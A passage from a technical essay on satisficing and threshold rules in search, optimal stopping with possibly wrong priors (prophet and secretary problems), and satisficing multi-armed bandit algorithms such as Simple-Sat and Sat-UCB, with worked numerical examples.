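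With a fixed number of candidates and no cost per look, letting the first 37% pass gives the best chance of finding the most valuable person. But that chance is only 37%, and the average value of the person chosen is 81. Letting the first 9% pass raises the average to nearly 92. Searchers who let about 10% pass meet around 34 people before choosing, compared with 74 under the 37% rule.

The shorter search also reduces the chance of a bad result. A searcher who follows the 37% rule ends up with someone in the bottom quarter more than 9% of the time, often because the best person was among those the searcher let pass. Letting only 3% pass reduces this to less than 1%.

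Todd and Miller also tested the rules on 1,000 people and found that the best number to let pass rose only slightly. They concluded that letting twelve people pass, a rule they call "Try a Dozen", works well for any group from 100 to several thousand. This tests robustness to one kind of model error, since the searcher doesn't need to know the size of the group. It is weaker evidence that satisficing can beat optimising, because the 37% rule maximises the chance of finding the single best person, and Todd and Miller's main comparisons judge it by other standards.

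Their simulations also deducted no points for each meeting. If each meeting took away 2 points, the equivalent of 0.02 in the boat example, a searcher who let ten people pass before choosing would end up with about 25 points. Letting one person pass and taking the next who is better would leave about 63. A searcher who knew the distribution could set a threshold of 80 and end up with about 80. A searcher who doesn't know the distribution should therefore use very few meetings to set the threshold, but would still end up about 17 points below one who does.

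Try a Dozen fails badly when the other people are choosing too. Todd and Miller simulated 100 men and 100 women who had to accept each other. When everyone used the rule, only about eight couples formed, because almost everyone's threshold ruled out the people willing to accept them. When they let only one person pass instead of a dozen, about half found a partner, but the partners' values differed by nearly 25 points on average. When they set the threshold five points below their own value, most found well-matched partners.

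However, people may not know their own value. Todd and Miller found that searchers could still do well by raising or lowering their thresholds in response to early offers and rejections. This feedback corrected the error caused by the original rule's assumption that candidates never say no, without requiring searchers to model anyone else's choices.

A still simpler procedure is the "one-bounce rule", which the economist John Hey identified in experiments. The searcher keeps looking while each option is better than the last, and returns to the previous option as soon as one is worse. For the boat, this rule yields about 0.66 if the highest offer is 1 and 0.52 if it is 0.8. It falls well short of the best threshold in both cases, but it needs no model and can't lead to an endless search. Todd and Miller cite other simulations, by Martin and Moon, in which some simple rules came within 3% of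 the optimum.

### Satisficing on several attributes

In Bearden and Connolly's *Multi-attribute sequential search*, participants encountered options with two attributes and had to pay to learn about each one. In one version, they saw the attribute's exact value. In another, they set a threshold for the attribute and learned only whether the option was above or below it, as in Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

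Compared with the optimal rule, people tended to stop too early when they saw exact numbers and too late when they set their own thresholds. This is evidence about behaviour, since it measures how far people were from the optimum for a known problem. It also shows that how people receive information can change the direction of their mistakes.

In *On Optimal Satisficing*, Bearden and Connolly (2008) argue that simple policies of this kind can achieve excellent results. A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an option is worth the sum of two attributes, each uniform between 0 and 1, and checking an attribute costs 0.02. A searcher who learns the exact values and uses them optimally receives 1.445 on average. A satisficer who learns only whether each attribute meets a threshold does best with thresholds of 0.69 on the first and 0.59 on the second, and receives 1.434 on average,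 less than 1% below the optimum.

The satisficer needs a good model to choose those thresholds, and two demanding thresholds are worse than one because an option has to pass both. Requiring 0.5 on each attribute still yields 1.38, but if the requirement is 0.9 on each, only one option in a hundred qualifies and the satisficer loses 0.3 on average.

### Thresholds in a laboratory

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people search as Simon described. Each option was a sum of money written out in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so participants had to calculate its value. They chose from 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations. The values came from a roughly exponential distribution with an average of about $4, and the instructions included a graph of it.

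In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12, or 17% of the maximum. The last column of the table shows the threshold that best explains when they stopped searching. The estimate excludes people who never switched options or didn't appear to use a threshold.

| Options | Operations | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated threshold |
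|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 |

To follow the search more closely, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students. Students were paid for whichever option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep their best option so far selected. Most switched almost exclusively from lower to higher values, as people would if they examined options one at a time. For the 68 students who clearly searched this way, a fixed threshold correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple options and about 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

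The data fit two other explanations less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a good option immediately would have kept looking, but these students stopped quickly. If students had examined every option and only made arithmetic mistakes, they would have switched to worse options more often than they did. The fitted model of arithmetic mistakes also predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

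The thresholds were only partly optimal. Students accepted less when the sums were harder, as they should when each look takes more effort. But they also demanded more when there were more options, whereas in Caplin and colleagues' model the best threshold depends on the distribution of values and the cost of a look, not on the number of options. With an average value of $4, the expected gain from one more look when the best option so far is worth exactly the threshold $z$ is approximately $4e^{-z/4}$ dollars. The students' thresholds for simple sums would therefore be optimal only if the effort of each calculation cost them the equivalent of about 32 cents among 10 options and about 6 cents among 40.

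In the version with a random payment time, later choices were less and less likely to count, so the best threshold fell as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found lower thresholds than in the standard version in four of the six conditions, but no evidence that students lowered them during a round. They suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. The experiment supports Simon's description of how people search, but it does not test whether their thresholds would do better than calculated ones when the model is wrong, because the students knew the distribution of values.

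### Thresholds in the used-car market

Used-car dealers don't have that information. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) used online listings and interviews to study how German dealers set prices. They found that 97% of 628 dealers started with a high price, left it unchanged for a while and then lowered it if the car hadn't sold. The price works as an aspiration level that the dealer lowers after failing to sell, much like the boat seller's switch from 0.8 to 0.7.

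Dealers adapted the starting price, waiting time and size of the reductions to local conditions, including the number of competitors, population density and income per head. Their rule explains why prices start high and stay unchanged for long periods. It can also explain what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer offers two nearly identical cars at different prices. The car that has been on sale longer will have had more reductions.

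The market as a whole nevertheless resembled an economic model in which firms set equilibrium prices, where no firm could earn more by changing its price alone. Prices across a market can therefore look optimal even if no dealer calculates an optimum, so we can't infer how individual dealers decide from a good fit to the whole market.

These findings describe what dealers do, but dealers might all use a rule that earns less than some alternative. An earlier version of the study, Artinger and Gigerenzer's *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, also compared profits and reported "first evidence" that the dealers' rule can earn more under uncertainty than the equilibrium strategy. That comparison comes closer to testing robustness, but it covers only one market and one alternative. A maximiser who estimated local demand and revised the estimate whenever a car failed to sell would also lower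 prices over time, and could be a stronger competitor than the equilibrium strategy.

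## Stopping rules when the assumed distribution of offers is wrong

The boat seller could keep advertising for as long as they liked. Suppose instead that exactly $n$ buyers will each make one offer. The seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and a refused buyer doesn't return. The seller no longer pays to see offers, so the only mistakes are to stop too early or too late.

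The usual measure of a stopping rule in this problem is its competitive ratio, the expected value of the offer it accepts divided by the expected value of the highest of the $n$ offers. A prophet who could foresee all the offers would take the highest, so mathematicians call a guaranteed minimum ratio a "prophet inequality".

Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, study a seller who has an assumed distribution of offers but can't be sure that it is right. They give each rule two scores. Let $A(D,D')$ be the expected value of the accepted offer when the real distribution is $D$ and the seller assumes $D'$, and let $M(D)$ be the expected highest offer. Then

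$$\text{consistency} = \inf_{D} \frac{A(D,D)}{M(D)}, \qquad \text{robustness} = \inf_{D,\,D'} \frac{A(D,D')}{M(D)}.$$

A stopping rule's consistency is the share of the best possible result that it guarantees when the assumed distribution is right, and its robustness is the share it guarantees however wrong the assumption is. Robustness has a different meaning in info-gap theory, where it is the size of error that an option can tolerate.

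### Using the distribution and ignoring it

A seller who knows the distribution can work backwards from the last buyer. With no buyers left, refusing an offer yields nothing, so $V_0 = 0$. With $k$ buyers left, the seller can expect

$$V_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(X, V_{k-1})\right],$$

where $X$ is the next offer. The seller should accept an offer if it is at least as large as the expected value of continuing. If offers are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.85 with nine buyers left, 0.625 with two left and 0.5 with one left. From ten buyers the seller can expect 0.861, while the highest of ten offers averages 0.909, so the ratio is about 0.95. Other distributions are less favourable, but when all the offers come from the same known distribution, this rule guarantees a ratio of about 0.745. No rule can guarantee more.

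At the other extreme is the secretary rule, named after the problem of hiring a secretary from candidates who arrive in random order. It is the 37% rule that Todd and Miller tested, and it uses no distribution at all. To see what it guarantees, let the offers arrive at random times between 0 and 1. The seller lets everything pass until time $t$, then takes the first offer that beats all the earlier ones. Suppose the best offer arrives at a later time $s$. The seller is still waiting for it only if the best of the offers before it arrived before $t$, which has probability $t/s$. The chance of getting the best offer is therefore

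$$\int_t^1 \frac{t}{s}\,ds = t\ln\frac{1}{t}.$$

This is largest at $t = 1/e$, where it also equals $1/e$, or about 0.368. A seller who gets the highest offer 36.8% of the time, however high it is, receives on average at least 36.8% of the highest offer's expected value. The secretary rule's consistency and robustness are therefore both $1/e$. If $n$ is large, no rule that starts without knowledge of the distribution can guarantee more.

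These guarantees are for the worst-case distributions, and the difference between the two rules is often smaller. If 100 offers are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, the known-distribution rule yields about 1.98 on average and the secretary rule about 1.81.

### How the known-distribution rule fails

Both rules stop at a threshold, but the known-distribution rule has a robustness of zero. For example, suppose the seller assumes that offers are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, but each of the 100 offers is actually 0.5 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0.

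While any buyer remains, the seller expects at least 1.5 from waiting, and so refuses every 0.5 until the last buyer. The seller accepts whatever that buyer offers, which is 0.5 with probability 1/100, or 0.005 on average. At least one of the 100 buyers offers 0.5 with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, so the highest offer averages 0.317. On average, the seller therefore gets about 1.6% of the average highest offer. With 1,000 buyers and a probability of 1/1,000, the share would be about 0.16%.

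The secretary rule does far better here, as long as the seller never accepts a 0 and ranks equal offers at random. The top-ranked 0.5 is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. The seller gets 0.5 whenever that offer is among the last 63, so the ratio is about 63%.

Underestimating the offers is just as bad. Suppose the seller assumes that offers are uniform between 0 and 1, when 99% of them are 1 and 1% are 1,000. The seller accepts the first offer, which averages 11, about 1.7% of the 634 that the highest of 100 offers averages.

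A threshold doesn't by itself make a stopping rule robust to a wrong model. The secretary rule's threshold comes from the actual offers, so it rises and falls with the real market, while the known-distribution rule's thresholds come entirely from the model.

These two sellers could easily have noticed their mistakes. An offer of 0 is impossible if offers are uniform between 1 and 2, so the first such offer should have made the seller abandon the model. Mistakes are harder to notice when the early offers look normal.

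### A rule with three phases

The seller could pick one of the two rules at random beforehand. Choosing the secretary rule with probability 0.54 gives a robustness of 0.20 and a consistency of about 0.54. Kehne and Kesselheim's three-phase rule does better by using both kinds of threshold in a single sequence. Offers again arrive at random times between 0 and 1.

1. Until time $\tau_1$, the seller refuses everything.
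2. From $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the seller accepts an offer if it is the best so far and also exceeds a fixed level. The level comes from the assumed distribution, and on average one of the $n$ offers should exceed it.
3. After $\tau_2$, the seller accepts any offer that is the best so far.

If the assumed distribution is much too low, every offer exceeds the level, so the seller follows the secretary rule with an observation period that ends at $\tau_1$ and gets the best offer with probability $\tau_1\ln(1/\tau_1)$. If it is much too high, no offer exceeds the level before $\tau_2$, so the observation period effectively lasts until $\tau_2$ and the probability is $\tau_2\ln(1/\tau_2)$.

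A level between these extremes can't reduce the chance below the smaller of the chances at the two extremes. If the best offer is below the level, the seller can take it only after $\tau_2$, and the chance of taking it is $\tau_2\ln(1/\tau_2)$. If the best offer is above the level, the chance is at least $\tau_1\ln(1/\tau_1)$, because the level only makes the seller less likely to have accepted an earlier offer.

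Kehne and Kesselheim choose the two times so that these guarantees are equal:

$$\tau_1\ln\frac{1}{\tau_1} = \tau_2\ln\frac{1}{\tau_2} = \gamma.$$

The rule's robustness is then at least $\gamma$. When there are many offers, its consistency is at least

$$\gamma + e^{-\tau_1} - e^{-\tau_2}.$$

If the assumed distribution is right, the first offer above the level arrives in the second phase with probability $e^{-\tau_1} - e^{-\tau_2}$. The seller accepts that offer because all the earlier ones were lower.

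For a robustness of 0.20, $\tau_1$ is about 0.079 and $\tau_2$ about 0.772. With 100 buyers, the seller refuses the first 8 offers, applies both tests to the next 69, and takes the first of the last 23 that beats every earlier offer. The consistency is about 0.66. In the earlier example, where the seller expected offers between 1 and 2, the level would be 1.99 and no offer would qualify in the second phase. The last 23 buyers would still give the seller about 23% of the expected maximum, compared with 1.6% under the known-distribution rule.

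| Robustness | Consistency of the three-phase rule | Consistency from tossing a coin between the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.745 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

As the three-phase rule's robustness increases, its consistency at first increases too. A fixed level is too high when few buyers remain, so relaxing it near the end helps even if the model is right. But at very low robustness the rule is worse than the coin toss, because its fixed level only crudely approximates the falling thresholds of the known-distribution rule. Kehne and Kesselheim therefore recommend mixing the three-phase and known-distribution rules when robustness is very low. Using the three-phase rule with $\gamma = 0.23$ about 43% of the time, and the known-distribution rule otherwise, gives a robustness of 0.10 and a consistency of about 0.705.

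Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, independently developed a similar rule in which the level falls during the second phase. At a robustness of 0.01, this raises the consistency to 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a fixed level. (A coin toss between the extremes would still reach 0.73 there, so this rule also needs mixing at the low end.)

Bai and colleagues also explain why the seller should accept an offer only if it is the best so far. The known-distribution rule has no such requirement, so as its thresholds fall, the seller may accept an offer lower than one refused earlier. That is sensible if the model is right. But if the real offers are all far above the assumed ones, every offer passes the threshold, and the seller can identify the good ones only by comparing them with earlier offers.

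### Why no rule can have both guarantees

Kehne and Kesselheim prove that no rule can achieve the ideal combination of a consistency of 0.745 and a robustness of $1/e$, even if it revises its thresholds as offers come in.

Kehne and Kesselheim's proof starts with a distribution for which no seller can achieve more than 0.745. Here, a seller who wants to come close to 0.745 must usually accept the first high offer if it comes early. They then construct a second distribution with more of these high offers and, very rarely, an enormous one. A seller who assumes the original distribution will probably accept an early high offer and miss the enormous one. Learning doesn't help, because the first high offer looks the same under both distributions and the seller has to answer it before seeing a second.

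Their bound shows that some loss is unavoidable but gives little information about its size. For a rule with a robustness of $1/e$, the upper limit it sets on consistency is only a few billionths below 0.745. The best rule in either paper has a consistency of 0.368 at that robustness, so the highest achievable consistency could be almost anywhere between those two values.

Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for a seller who cares only about the probability of getting the single best offer. With a known distribution, a rule can guarantee a probability of at most about 0.580. The secretary rule guarantees $1/e$ even if the assumed distribution is wrong. No rule can guarantee both. In their proof, the real distribution may be the assumed one with all values above some unknown limit removed. The seller knows only that the limit is at least as high as the best offer so far, and so can't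 tell whether better offers are still possible.

For this goal, they also find the best trade-off among rules that accept an offer only if it is the best so far and exceeds a falling threshold. These rules fix their thresholds in advance. Bai and colleagues suggest that a rule could instead move towards the secretary rule when the offers look unlikely under the model, but they leave analysing such a rule to future work.

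### When the distribution is only slightly wrong

Robustness in this sense allows for any error, however implausible. But a seller may have good reason to think the assumed distribution is nearly right, and want to know whether a small error does little damage.

Dütting and Kesselheim (2019), in *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors*, studied this question for sellers who set prices using a similar but incorrect distribution. A posted price is a threshold, since the seller accepts any buyer willing to pay it. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, summarise the result for stopping rules: an error of $\varepsilon$ in the distribution reduces the expected result by an amount proportional to $n\varepsilon$, when offers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (They also credit Kehne and Kesselheim with a rule that has both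 a consistency of 0.745 and a robustness of $1/e$, which is the combination that Kehne and Kesselheim prove impossible.)

The reason is easiest to see if $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. We can then pair each real offer with an imaginary offer from the assumed distribution so that the two differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that any of the $n$ pairs differ is at most $n\varepsilon$. If none differ, the seller's rule gives the same result for the real and imaginary offers. Otherwise, the results differ by at most 1. The expected result therefore changes by at most $n\varepsilon$. With 100 offers and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the change is at most 0.01.

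Kehne and Kesselheim show that an error of order $1/n$ can make the assumed distribution nearly useless. Suppose the seller assumes that every offer will be 0, but each offer is in fact 0 with probability $1-c/n$ and otherwise comes from a distribution unknown to the seller. The total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of each offer is at most $c/n$, which approaches 0 as the number of buyers $n$ grows. But about $c$ of the offers will be above 0, and the assumed distribution contains no information about them. The seller again faces the secretary problem, with about $c$ serious buyers, and if $c$ is large, no rule can guarantee much more than $1/e$ of the expected maximum.

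The two results are compatible because an error of $c/n$ makes $n\varepsilon$ equal to $c$. If $c$ is at least 1, the additive bound guarantees nothing, because it allows the seller to lose 1 or more and no offer exceeds 1.

The additive bound limits the seller's absolute loss, rather than the loss as a share of the highest offer. A loss of 0.01 is minor if the highest offer averages 0.5, but could be all that the seller could expect to get if it averages 0.01. A seller who would be content with a result close to the optimum in pounds can rely on the additive bound when $n\varepsilon$ is small, but it doesn't protect a seller who wants a fixed share of whatever the market offers.

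These results depend on the same rare high offers that mattered in costly search. With 100 buyers, roughly the top 1% of the distribution decides the result, and a model can be accurate about the other 99% but badly wrong about that part. A seller needs a lot of data to learn about these high offers. If the number of past offers from the real distribution is much smaller than $n$, the best possible guarantee is still about $1/e$. With $n-1$ past offers, the seller can guarantee about 0.63, and with a large enough multiple of $n$, the guarantee approaches 0.745. The three-phase rule can also set its level from past offers, and it stays robust even if those offers are completely misleading.

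### Offers from different distributions

Now suppose that each buyer's offer comes from a different distribution instead of a shared one, and that the seller knows these distributions and the order in which the buyers will arrive. A single threshold then guarantees half of the expected value of the highest offer. Brüstle and colleagues describe two thresholds that work, the median of the highest offer and half of its expected value.

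The proof for half the expected value is short. Let $M$ be the expected highest offer, $T$ the threshold and $p$ the probability that at least one offer reaches $T$. The seller receives at least $T$ with probability $p$, plus any amount by which the accepted offer exceeds $T$. The seller is still free when any given buyer arrives with probability at least $1-p$. The excess is therefore worth at least $1-p$ times the expected sum of all the amounts by which offers exceed $T$, and that sum is at least $M-T$. In total, the seller can expect at least

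$$pT + (1-p)(M-T).$$

If $T = M/2$, this equals $M/2$ whatever $p$ is.

No rule can guarantee the seller more than half of the highest offer's average value. Suppose the first buyer always offers 1, and the second offers 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0. The seller can expect 1 from either buyer, while the highest offer averages 1.99.

If the seller misjudges $M$, the same formula shows that the expected result is still at least a weighted average of $T$ and $M-T$, so it can't be below the smaller of the two.

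| Seller's estimate of the expected highest offer | Guaranteed share of the real one |
|---|---|
| Half the real value | 25% |
| 20% too low | 40% |
| Correct | 50% |
| 20% too high | 40% |
| Twice the real value | 0% |

This threshold tolerates moderate errors because it depends on only one number from the model. As with the boat, overestimating that number by a large factor is more dangerous than underestimating it by the same factor.

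The seller doesn't need to know the distributions. Kehne and Kesselheim cite a 2020 result by Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg that one past offer from each distribution is enough to guarantee one half, if the seller accepts the first new offer that beats the highest past one. This protects strongly against noise, since one offer per buyer gives a very poor estimate of a distribution. But the past offers must come from the same distributions as the new ones, so the guarantee gives no protection if the market has changed.

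Kehne and Kesselheim show that no rule for choosing among $n$ offers can have a robustness better than about $1/n$ if the assumed distributions can be arbitrarily wrong and the buyers' order is fixed. Each real offer might be a thousand times larger than the one before, until at some unpredictable point all the remaining offers are 0. The seller can do little better than pick one of the $n$ positions at random. The secretary rule avoids this problem only when the best offer is equally likely to come at any point.

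### A cautious forecast of the best offer

Brüstle and colleagues still assume that the seller knows every buyer's distribution, and they add a forecast of the highest offer that will actually arrive. They call the forecast conservative if it is never above that offer. A conservative forecast has quality $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, if it is always at least $\alpha$ times the highest offer. For example, if the quality is 0.8 and the highest offer is 100, the forecast is between 80 and 100.

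The seller calculates a base threshold from the distributions, then uses the higher of that and the forecast. If the seller knows $\alpha$, the best possible guarantee is $1/(2-\alpha)$. A seller who doesn't know $\alpha$ can set the base threshold so that three quarters of the expected highest offer comes from cases where the highest offer reaches it. This guarantees at least $1/2+\alpha^3/4$.

| Quality of the forecast | Guarantee if the seller knows the quality | Guarantee if the seller doesn't |
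|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The base threshold has to be fairly low for the forecast to be useful. Suppose the first buyer offers 1 for certain, and the second offers 2 or 0 with equal probability. The median rule allows a threshold of 2. With that threshold, the seller would refuse the first buyer even after a perfect forecast that 1 will be the highest offer, and would receive 1 on average, two thirds of the expected maximum of 1.5. With a base threshold of 1 or less, the seller would follow the forecast and receive 1.5 on average.

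A seller who doesn't know how good the forecast is can't improve on the last row of the table. Brüstle and colleagues prove that any rule guaranteeing more than 0.75 when the forecast is perfect must guarantee less than 0.5 when it is worthless.

If forecasts are conservative, meaning never too high, the seller can gain from good ones and still keep the usual guarantee of one half when they are bad. When a forecast is too low, the seller uses the base threshold, but a forecast that is too high could make the seller refuse every offer. If the seller knows that forecasts are at most 10% too high, dividing them by 1.1 makes them conservative again but slightly lowers their quality. If there is no limit on how much too high they might be, the guarantees with a correct forecast and with a wrong one can add up to at most 1, so raising the first above one half lowers the second by at least as much.

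## Bandit problems in which any arm above a threshold will do

The boat seller chooses only once, but many choices recur, and the decision maker can then learn about an option from the results of choosing it. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. At each step, a learner plays one of $K$ options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know and can estimate only by playing that arm.

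In *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) mention choosing a radio channel as a possible application. Suppose an operator has 20 channels whose average reception quality is 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. For each message, the operator picks a channel and gets a noisy reading of its quality, with a standard deviation of 1. A maximiser wants to send as many messages as possible on the best channel, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 is content with any of the top four.

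### Why a maximiser keeps exploring

Suppose the operator has tried a channel $n$ times, and its readings average $d$ below the quality of the current favourite. The channel might still be the better one. If it is really as good as the favourite, the probability of such bad luck is roughly $e^{-nd^2/2}$. Giving up on the best channel by mistake would cost something at every remaining step, so over $T$ steps the operator needs this probability to be no more than about $1/T$. Setting the two equal gives

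$$n = \frac{2\ln T}{d^2}.$$

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner that must do well whatever the arms are worth needs, in the long run, at least $2\ln T/d^2$ trials of an arm worth $d$ less than the best, where $T$ is the total number of trials. For a channel 0.15 below the best, that is about 820 trials in 10,000 messages and about 1,230 in a million. Each of these trials adds $d$ to the learner's regret, so the regret grows at least as fast as $\ln T$ multiplied by the sum of $2/d_i$ over all the inferior arms.

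UCB1, an algorithm from 2002, has regret that grows at this logarithmic rate. It gives each arm an index and always plays the arm with the highest one. In the version that Michel and colleagues use, the index of arm $i$ at step $t$ is

$$U_i(t) = \hat v_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln f(t)}{n_i}}, \qquad f(t) = 1 + t\ln^2 t,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it. The second part is an allowance for bad luck. It shrinks each time the learner plays the arm and creeps up while the learner plays others, so UCB1 eventually returns to every arm, however poor.

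Satisficing regret is the expected shortfall against the threshold $\tau$. UCB1 keeps going back to channels below 0.8, so its satisficing regret also grows with $\ln T$.

### Simple-Sat

A satisficer can avoid this growth because it compares each arm with a number it already knows, not with an unknown best arm. It must still keep checking the arm it chooses. After any fixed number of trials there is some chance that this arm is below the threshold, and if the satisficer stopped checking, the loss from that mistake would grow in proportion to time. Continued checking needs no extra trials, because the satisficer sees a reward from the arm it is playing at every step.

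Michel and colleagues' first algorithm, Simple-Sat, works as follows.

1. Play every arm once.
2. At each later step, if at least one arm has an average reward of $\tau$ or more, play the arm with the highest average.
3. If no arm does, pick one of the $K$ arms at random.

Let $g_i = \tau - v_i$ be the shortfall of an arm below the threshold, and let $m = v^* - \tau$ be the margin by which the best arm exceeds it. If $m$ is positive, the satisficing regret satisfies

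$$S_T \leq \sum_{i:\,v_i<\tau}\left(g_i + \frac{2}{g_i} + \frac{2g_i}{m^2}\right).$$

The number of steps $T$ doesn't appear on the right, so the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues.

The first term is the loss from trying each bad arm once. The second is the loss from playing bad arms again when their average reward reaches the threshold by luck. For a bad arm $i$, the average of $n$ rewards does so with probability at most $e^{-ng_i^2/2}$. Summing over all $n$ shows that the expected number of these extra plays is at most $2/g_i^2$, and each one adds $g_i$ to the loss.

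The third term arises because the best arm's average can fall below the threshold by chance. The learner picks at random only when every arm's average is below the threshold. It is then as likely to pick the best arm as any particular bad one, so the expected number of random plays is the same for both. Each play of the best arm adds evidence about it, and by the same sum as before, the expected number of its plays made while its average is below the threshold is at most $2/m^2$. The expected number of random plays of each bad arm is therefore also at most $2/m^2$.

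For the 20 channels, the three terms are about 7, 135 and 604, so the satisficing regret can't exceed about 746. An operator who always picked at random would lose 0.34 per message against the threshold and would take about 2,200 messages to lose 746, so the guarantee is of no use before then.

Michel and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every algorithm incurs regret of at least order $1/g_i$ for each bad arm. They leave open whether the third term, the largest one here, is necessary.

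### Sat-UCB

Simple-Sat fails badly if no arm reaches the threshold. Every arm's average eventually stays below $\tau$, and the learner then picks at random for ever. Michel and colleagues designed Sat-UCB for cases where the threshold may not be realisable.

1. Play every arm once.
2. At each later step, if any arm's average is at least $\tau$, play one of those arms.
3. If no average reaches $\tau$ but some UCB1 indices do, pick one of the arms with those indices at random.
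4. If no index reaches $\tau$ either, play the arm with the highest index.

The third step keeps testing arms that could still be good enough. The fourth is ordinary UCB1, which the learner uses when the evidence suggests that no arm is above the threshold.

When some arm exceeds the threshold, Sat-UCB has the same limit on satisficing regret as Simple-Sat, except that the last term becomes $7g_i/m^2$. The extra $5g_i/m^2$ covers the possibility that the best arm's index falls below the threshold. For the 20 channels, this raises the limit from 746 to about 2,260. In exchange for this larger constant, Sat-UCB's ordinary regret when no arm exceeds the threshold has the same long-run limit as UCB1's, the sum of $2/d_i$ times $\ln T$, where $d_i$ is an arm's distance below the best one.

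### A mistaken lower bound

These limits contradicted an earlier result. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2017), in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, claimed that a satisficer who wants to be certain must play every unsatisfactory arm a number of times that grows with $\ln T$. They concluded that such a learner would never stop exploring. (They did find that the regret could stay finite for a learner content with some lower level of confidence.)

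Their proof used a known lower bound for a different problem, in which the learner plays $k$ arms at every step and wants the $k$ best. They set $k$ to the number of arms that reach the threshold and treated the two problems as equivalent. Michel and colleagues point out that the satisficer needs only one of those arms. In the radio example, $k$ is 4. An operator who had to use four channels at once would need to distinguish the channel worth 0.80 from the one worth 0.75, because mistaking one for the other would reduce the reward in every round. An operator who uses one channel at a time and has found the one worth 0.95 can ignore both.

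Simple-Sat never commits permanently to an arm. It keeps playing an arm while its average reward stays above the threshold and switches if the average falls below it. The total expected loss from playing arms that aren't good enough is finite.

The contradiction doesn't come from a difference in definitions. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, the regret of a learner who demands certainty is exactly the satisficing regret used here. The 2017 definition can only make that regret smaller, so a constant upper bound on satisficing regret also holds under the 2017 definition.

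Reverdy and colleagues also studied a threshold for each single reward instead of the average. Suppose one channel averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a 56% chance of giving a reading of at least 0.8, and the second has a 60% chance. An operator who needs every message to get through should prefer the second, despite its lower average. The task is then an ordinary bandit problem in which the reward is 1 for a reading that meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. Reverdy and colleagues call this "robust satisficing", but it protects only against variable rewards and doesn't address model error.

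### Simulations with 20 arms

Michel and colleagues simulated the problem described above, with 20 arms worth 0 to 0.95, normally distributed noise and a threshold of 0.8. They ran each algorithm 100 times. Sat-UCB settled on a satisfactory arm and its satisficing regret stopped growing, while the regret of UCB1 and three other algorithms kept rising. One of those three, Reverdy and colleagues' satisficing algorithm, did worse than the maximising algorithm they had based it on.

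A simplified version called Sat-UCB+ performed best. It omits the third step, so it uses UCB1 whenever no average reaches the threshold. Nobody has proved that its satisficing regret stays constant. Michel and colleagues thought they had a proof for something very close to it, but a reviewer found an error.

They then raised the threshold to 1, which no arm reaches. Every algorithm's satisficing regret then grows in proportion to time, so it is a poor basis for comparison. Partly for this reason, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses ordinary regret even for satisficing problems. By ordinary regret, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1. It did worse early on, when it was picking at random among arms that might still have reached 1, and caught up later. Sat-UCB+ did much better than UCB1 over short periods and about the same over long ones.

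Setting the threshold slightly too high even helped Sat-UCB+, whose ordinary regret almost stopped growing when the threshold was close to the best arm's 0.95. A few good results from one of the better arms are enough to lift its average above such a threshold, and the algorithm then keeps playing that arm instead of exploring. A threshold far above every arm doesn't have this effect, because no average stays above it for long.

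### Continuous sets of arms

Simple-Sat and Sat-UCB start by playing every arm once, which is impossible if there are infinitely many arms, such as all the prices a shop could charge. Their guarantees also fail if the average reward changes smoothly with the price, because some prices then fall short of the threshold by arbitrarily small amounts, so the term $2/g_i$ has no upper limit.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) solved this in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* with SELECT, an algorithm that works in rounds. SELECT needs an ordinary maximising bandit algorithm whose average regret per step falls towards zero. If that algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of time, round $i$ works as follows.

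1. Run the maximising algorithm for $4^i$ steps, then pick one of those steps at random and take the arm played then as the candidate.
2. Play the candidate $4^i$ times.
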